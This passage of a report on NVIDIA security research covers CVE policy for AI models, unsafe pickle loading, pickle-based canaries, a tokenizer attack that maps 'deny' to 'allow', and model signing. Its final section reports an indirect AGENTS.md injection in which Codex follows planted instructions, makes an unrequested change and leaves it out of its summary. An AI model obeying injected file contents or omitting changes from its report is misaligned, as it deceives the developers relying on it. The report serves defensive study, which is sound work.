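- **Flaws in the surrounding software:** The application or framework that loads or serves the model has a weakness, and NVIDIA thinks the CVE belongs there.
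- **Supply-chain problems:** Someone has tampered with the weights, the training data or the site that hosts them. NVIDIA would deal with these through checks on where a model came from.
- **Statistical behaviour:** The model memorises training data, shows bias or misreads a doctored picture. NVIDIA regards these as properties of machine learning in general, which the application has to allow for.

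NVIDIA would give a model a CVE only if the model failed at its intended job in a way that broke a security guarantee, and only if the problem was specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. It thinks models almost never meet these conditions. NVIDIA would not assign a CVE to a model because code runs when it loads. It blames the file format and the framework for that risk, and argues that converting the model to a safe format or changing frameworks removes it.

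NVIDIA allows one possible exception, which is when someone deliberately poisons the training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, such as mislabelling any picture that contains a certain mark. A CVE might then be useful because the harm is in one identifiable set of weights, though NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks would often work better.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) takes the opposite view. The company, which sells security products, wants the CVE Program to cover AI-specific risks because security teams already rely on its catalogue. It argues that the catalogue has blind spots because it lists flaws but not harmful objects, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets.

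The two companies are closest on deliberately poisoned models, where they disagree partly about what a CVE is for. Nobody can patch a poisoned model, so a CVE entry would not lead to a repair as most do. But it would let a company check whether it had the bad file. Verifying the publisher's identity would not catch a poisoned model that a trusted publisher had released by mistake. NVIDIA has the better argument on code that runs at load time, because an attacker can produce any number of malicious files, and one repair to the framework can stop all those that depend on the same flaw.

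### Unsafe loading in NVIDIA's own software

Two days before the post appeared, *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) described a flaw in Transformers4Rec, an NVIDIA library for recommendation systems. Loading a malicious checkpoint could give an attacker full control of the machine.

Two more flaws of this type in the library became public in 2026. NVIDIA's security staff wrote the CVE Program's entry for the first, *CVE-2026-24162* (2026), and issued a bulletin the same day, 26 May. The entry rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and covers all versions of the code before 11 March, so the fix was available about 11 weeks before the warning. The second flaw, described in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61990 · Nvidia · Transformers4Rec* (2026), followed in July with a rating of 4.3.

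NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building large language models and other AI systems, had similar flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-33241* (2026), also written by NVIDIA, describes one that let a malicious file run code when NeMo loaded it. NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.6.1. In June, *CVE-2026-24228* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed another unsafe-loading flaw in versions before 2.7.3. NVIDIA's own libraries still had this weakness three years after its red team warned researchers about it in 2023.

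These CVEs fit NVIDIA's argument that a CVE should be assigned to the vulnerable library rather than to a malicious model. Each identifies a library, and those for NeMo also give the version to install. A CVE for a particular malicious model would not have protected users from other malicious models.

Another NeMo flaw shows that a safe format does not remove the risk. Models on Hugging Face can come with their own Python code, which the standard software runs only if the user agrees. Cherny found that NeMo enabled that permission automatically when it imported a model. The code was separate from the weights, so storing the weights as safetensors would have made no difference. Cato Networks reported the flaw on 10 September 2025, and NVIDIA accepted the report the following February. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33236* (2026) lists version 2.6.1 as the first without the flaw.

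Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a related problem in NeMo and two other libraries, one used by Salesforce and one from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university. All three read settings from a model's metadata in a way that could run an attacker's code. These are still framework flaws, which fits NVIDIA's argument, but the frameworks themselves have to be fixed because changing the file format would not be enough.

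There is no sign that attackers have used the flaws in these CVE entries. When NVIDIA published CVE-2025-33241 and CVE-2026-24162, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either. As of 4 December 2026, OffSeq, which tracks attacks, had no evidence that anyone had exploited the July flaw in Transformers4Rec.

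## Demonstrations with model files, tokenizers and dependencies

Pickle's main weakness is that loading a file can run code. In July 2024, the NVIDIA AI Red Team published a demonstration of how defenders can use this to catch people who steal models.

### A decoy model with an alarm inside

A canary, or decoy that raises an alert, can be as simple as a false password that a security engineer leaves in a file for an intruder to try. Companies were watching their models with the same tools they used for any other sensitive data, and the team wanted an alarm that made use of the model file itself. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes the method in four steps:

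1. The engineer registers a hostname that nothing else uses with Thinkst Canary, a security service. Before a computer can connect to a hostname, it has to look up the numerical address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. According to Canarytokens' *DNS Canarytoken*, any attempt to look up the registered name triggers an alert.
2. She adds code to a pickle model that looks up this hostname when someone loads the file. The model otherwise works as before.
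3. She puts the file where authorized users have no reason to go. NVIDIA's example has the tempting name `super_secret_model.pkl`.
4. If an alert arrives, perhaps months later, security staff look for the intruder and close the gap that let them in.

Staff also need to know which decoy someone has loaded. Thinkst Canary advises customers to attach a descriptive note to each hostname because they may deploy thousands. NVIDIA's code records the file's location in this note. A lookup can also carry about 125 bytes of extra data, enough for the name of the intruder's machine. NVIDIA suggests extending the canary to identify machines in more detail but does not show how.

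Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) had already shown how to put code into a model. It introduced Fickling, a tool for reading and editing pickles, and used it to make a PyTorch model that sent the files in the user's current folder to a remote server. The NVIDIA team's idea was to use the same technique for defence. James Ruiz, a cadet at the US Military Academy, built the prototype with the team. Medicus Riddick, who co-wrote the post, hunts for intruders in a different NVIDIA security group, according to his NVIDIA profile.

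### What the printed code and bytes show

NVIDIA's Python code for making a canary is a mock and won't work if copied. The functions that should add code to the model and upload the result are empty. The function that registers the hostname is written, but the program calls it with the wrong argument name and would stop with an error.

Comparing the bytes of a model file before and after the change gives better evidence. The file holds a very small model from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

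| Part of the file | Original | With the canary |
|---|---|---|
| First 443 bytes | most of the model | the same |
| From byte 444 | the scikit-learn version number, then the end of the file at byte 474 | a call to `exec`, followed by `zlib.decompress` |

Python's `exec` runs text as code and `zlib.decompress` unpacks compressed data, so the added code is evidently stored compressed. NVIDIA describes the call as prepended, but the bytes show that the team inserted it near the end of the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a file in which the call does come first. The added instructions take up the first 51 bytes, and the original pickle follows.

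Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so a canary at the front or the end of the file will work if the whole file loads. If loading fails partway, only a canary at the front will send the alert. An intruder who does not have scikit-learn installed, for example, will get an error as soon as Python tries to load a scikit-learn class, before it reaches a canary at the end.

### When the canary stays silent

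The alarm depends on the intruder's computer running the added code and looking up the hostname. NVIDIA did not test how the canary responds to different intruders, but much of the answer follows from the design:

| What the intruder does | Is there an alert? |
|---|---|
| Copies the file | No |
| Lists its instructions without running them | No |
| Loads it with ordinary pickle on a connected computer | Yes |
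| Loads it on a computer that cannot reach outside DNS | No |
| Loads a PyTorch canary with the weights-only loader | No |

To detect theft as soon as a file is copied, a company also needs to record who downloads files from its storage. The canary's advantage is that it can still raise an alert after the file has left the company's network.

A careful intruder could find the canary without setting it off. The word `exec` is readable in the file's bytes, and in 2021 Trail of Bits showed that Fickling flags a similar call as almost certain evidence of a malicious file. PyTorch's weights-only loader, now the default, would also reveal the canary, because it refuses to import `exec` and its error message includes the name of the blocked function.

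That loader does not handle scikit-learn files like the one in NVIDIA's example, but a newer version of Fickling can protect programs that use Python's own pickle module. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a loader that stops whenever a file tries to import something outside an approved list. The company based the list on 3,000 pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. In its test, the tool caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by adding code to genuine models. NVIDIA makes canaries the same way, so the tool would very probably stop them too.

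Canaries are most likely to catch intruders who load stolen models carelessly. Such intruders may be common, since much of the code on Kaggle loaded pickles, but someone who targets an expensive model may well know that loading a pickle can run code.

NVIDIA says that well-placed canaries of any type have few false positives, but it reports no detection or false-positive rates. An automated job that loads every model in a store for testing would set off a canary. A decoy pickle would also look out of place in a company that keeps its real models as safetensors. NVIDIA prefers safetensors and offers canaries as an extra defence for organizations that still have reasons to support pickle. In a forum note about the post, the team invited readers to suggest more defensive uses for pickle.

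### Making "deny" mean "allow"

NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, published two weeks earlier, in June 2024, describes an attack that Safetensors would not stop, because the attack targets the tokenizer and does not change the weights. A language model's tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. It also turns the numbers that the model produces back into text. The model learns what each number means during training, so the tokenizer must keep matching tokens to the same numbers.

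That list is usually in a plain JSON file that anyone with permission can edit. Each token should have its own number, but common software does not enforce this. NVIDIA's example uses the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model, in which "deny" is 9772 and "allow" is 3499. The attacker changes the number for "deny" to 3499:

| Text | Tokenizer | Numbers the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| deny all unauthorized users | original | 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
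| deny all unauthorized users | altered | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |
| allow all unauthorized users | original | 101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102 |

The numbers 101 and 102 mark the beginning and end of the text. With the altered tokenizer, the model receives the same numbers as it would for the opposite instruction, so nothing in its input shows that the user wrote "deny". The identical numbers are enough to prove this, though NVIDIA does not report running a model on the altered input.

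An attacker can also corrupt the answer by altering the tokenizer. The model might correctly produce the number for "deny", but the tokenizer would convert it to "allow" before a person or program acts on the answer.

Both attacks require the ability to change the tokenizer file or the location a program loads it from. The attacker might break into the online repository, alter the file during the build of the software package that contains it, or edit the copy that Hugging Face's software keeps on the user's machine. A script in Jupyter's startup folder could also make the change each time a notebook opens. Jupysec checks that folder, among other places, for unexpected programs.

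Altering a tokenizer in an online repository is more worrying than altering it on a user's machine. One edit to the repository reaches everyone who downloads the file, while an attacker who can already edit local files can usually do plenty of other damage. NVIDIA notes that hundreds of models may share a tokenizer and that developers often retrain a model without changing its tokenizer. Tools that look for dangerous functions in model files would miss the change because the altered token list contains no code.

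A later paper, *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026), measures the harm from a different tokenizer attack, which targets developers who transplant a tokenizer from one language model to another. An attacker can plant a token that does no harm in the first model but disrupts the second. In one case study, the second model answered an ordinary prompt with the planted token repeated 256 times. The first model still passed its usual checks, so developers would not have found the attack by testing it.

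NVIDIA recommends tracking tokenizer versions, auditing tokenizers and checking that the tokenizer file is unchanged when the program runs. An earlier check is not enough, because an attacker could later direct the program to a different copy. NVIDIA also recommends logging the token numbers. If a log contains only the text, an investigator may see "deny" without knowing that the model received "allow".

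### Signing a model's files

The tokenizer post also mentioned a new group working on model signing at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's files so that a user can check who published them and that they are unchanged. The group released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025 and published the signature format as a standard in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard.

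The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character in the file. It then writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. Finally, it signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher should have.

The user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature with the publisher's public key or certificate. If someone has changed the number for "deny" in the tokenizer file, the file's hash no longer matches and the check fails. The software can do all this without loading the model, so a harmful pickle won't run during the check.

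NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes the company as the first major model hub to do this. The signature covers configuration files and tokenizers as well as weights. OpenSSF says it has worked with Kaggle on a prototype that would sign models automatically as users upload them.

A signature can reveal only changes made after a model is signed. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature each time someone uses it. NVIDIA signs just before publication. If someone tampered with a model between training and signing, NVIDIA would sign the altered version and users would see a valid signature.

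NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares the hashes of downloaded files, but users must verify the signature themselves. To do so, they must find the model's exact version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a separate command. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that signature verification was still manual for people who serve models to others, though a tool exists that can check a signature before a model starts.

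Model signing was a joint project of several companies, including Google and the security firm HiddenLayer. Daniel Major and Martin Sablotny, both NVIDIA security architects, helped lead it. Sablotny also wrote the post about NGC with Neha Hudait, a security product manager. Harang, another NVIDIA security architect, lists himself as the company's lead in starting the project. A slide in Lynch and Harang's *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, names both Sablotny and Harang as members of the Red Team.

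### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed these exact files, but not that the files are safe. If NVIDIA signed a model that contained a canary, for example, the model would pass the check and still run the hidden code.

*OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) argues that companies need to scan models as well as verify them. It cites a case from ordinary software, the SolarWinds attack, in which harmful code went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid signature. Pearcy works for HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the SolarWinds case does support it.

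A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that publishers release with a model but often leave unsigned. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it when the model runs. The OpenSSF format allows this, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do it.

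Instead of the files that the original publisher signed, many people run a quantized model, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Someone other than the publisher has usually made this version. That person can sign it, but the signature does not show that it came from the original model or that nobody added anything to it. To check, a user would have to repeat the quantization and compare the results.

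In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often the published information allows this for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded the full software environment that produced the file, partly because GGUF has no field for it. They still managed to work out the missing settings for four repositories and recreate seven of eight compressed files exactly. Publishers could therefore make checking much easier by recording more. Even an exact match would show only that the compression was not tampered with, since a harmful original produces a harmful copy.

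### A dependency that redirects a coding agent

In April 2026 the Red Team published a demonstration titled *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The altered file was AGENTS.md, in which developers can describe a project's rules for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex treats the file's contents as trusted guidance.

The team built a small test project that relied on a malicious package the team had written. When the package ran, it replaced the project's instructions. Codex then followed the new instructions, made a change the developer had not asked for and didn't mention the change in its summary. The test shows that a malicious package can influence an agent's work through a file the agent trusts. It covered only one arranged scenario, so it doesn't measure how often the attack would succeed with other projects or agents.

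The attacker needs the developer to install a malicious package, which can already run code. OpenAI raised this point after the team reported the problem on 1 July 2025, asking how much the attack added to the ordinary risk of a malicious package and whether a developer would notice the unwanted change when reviewing the code. NVIDIA replied that human review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the existing risk, and it planned no changes.

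NVIDIA called this "a fair assessment" but maintained that coding agents add a new dimension to the risk. Both positions are reasonable, because the attack gives an intruder little extra access, but the harmful change is now part of the agent's work. If a reviewer accepts it, it will stay in the project even after someone removes the malicious package.

The attack cannot begin without the package, so NVIDIA first advises developers to pin the exact version of each package they use and scan new ones before installing them. The team also recommends restricting which files an agent can read and change, raising an alert when an instruction file changes unexpectedly, and having a separate AI agent review the code, because the team doubts that human reviewers can keep up. It did not report testing whether these measures would have stopped its own attack.
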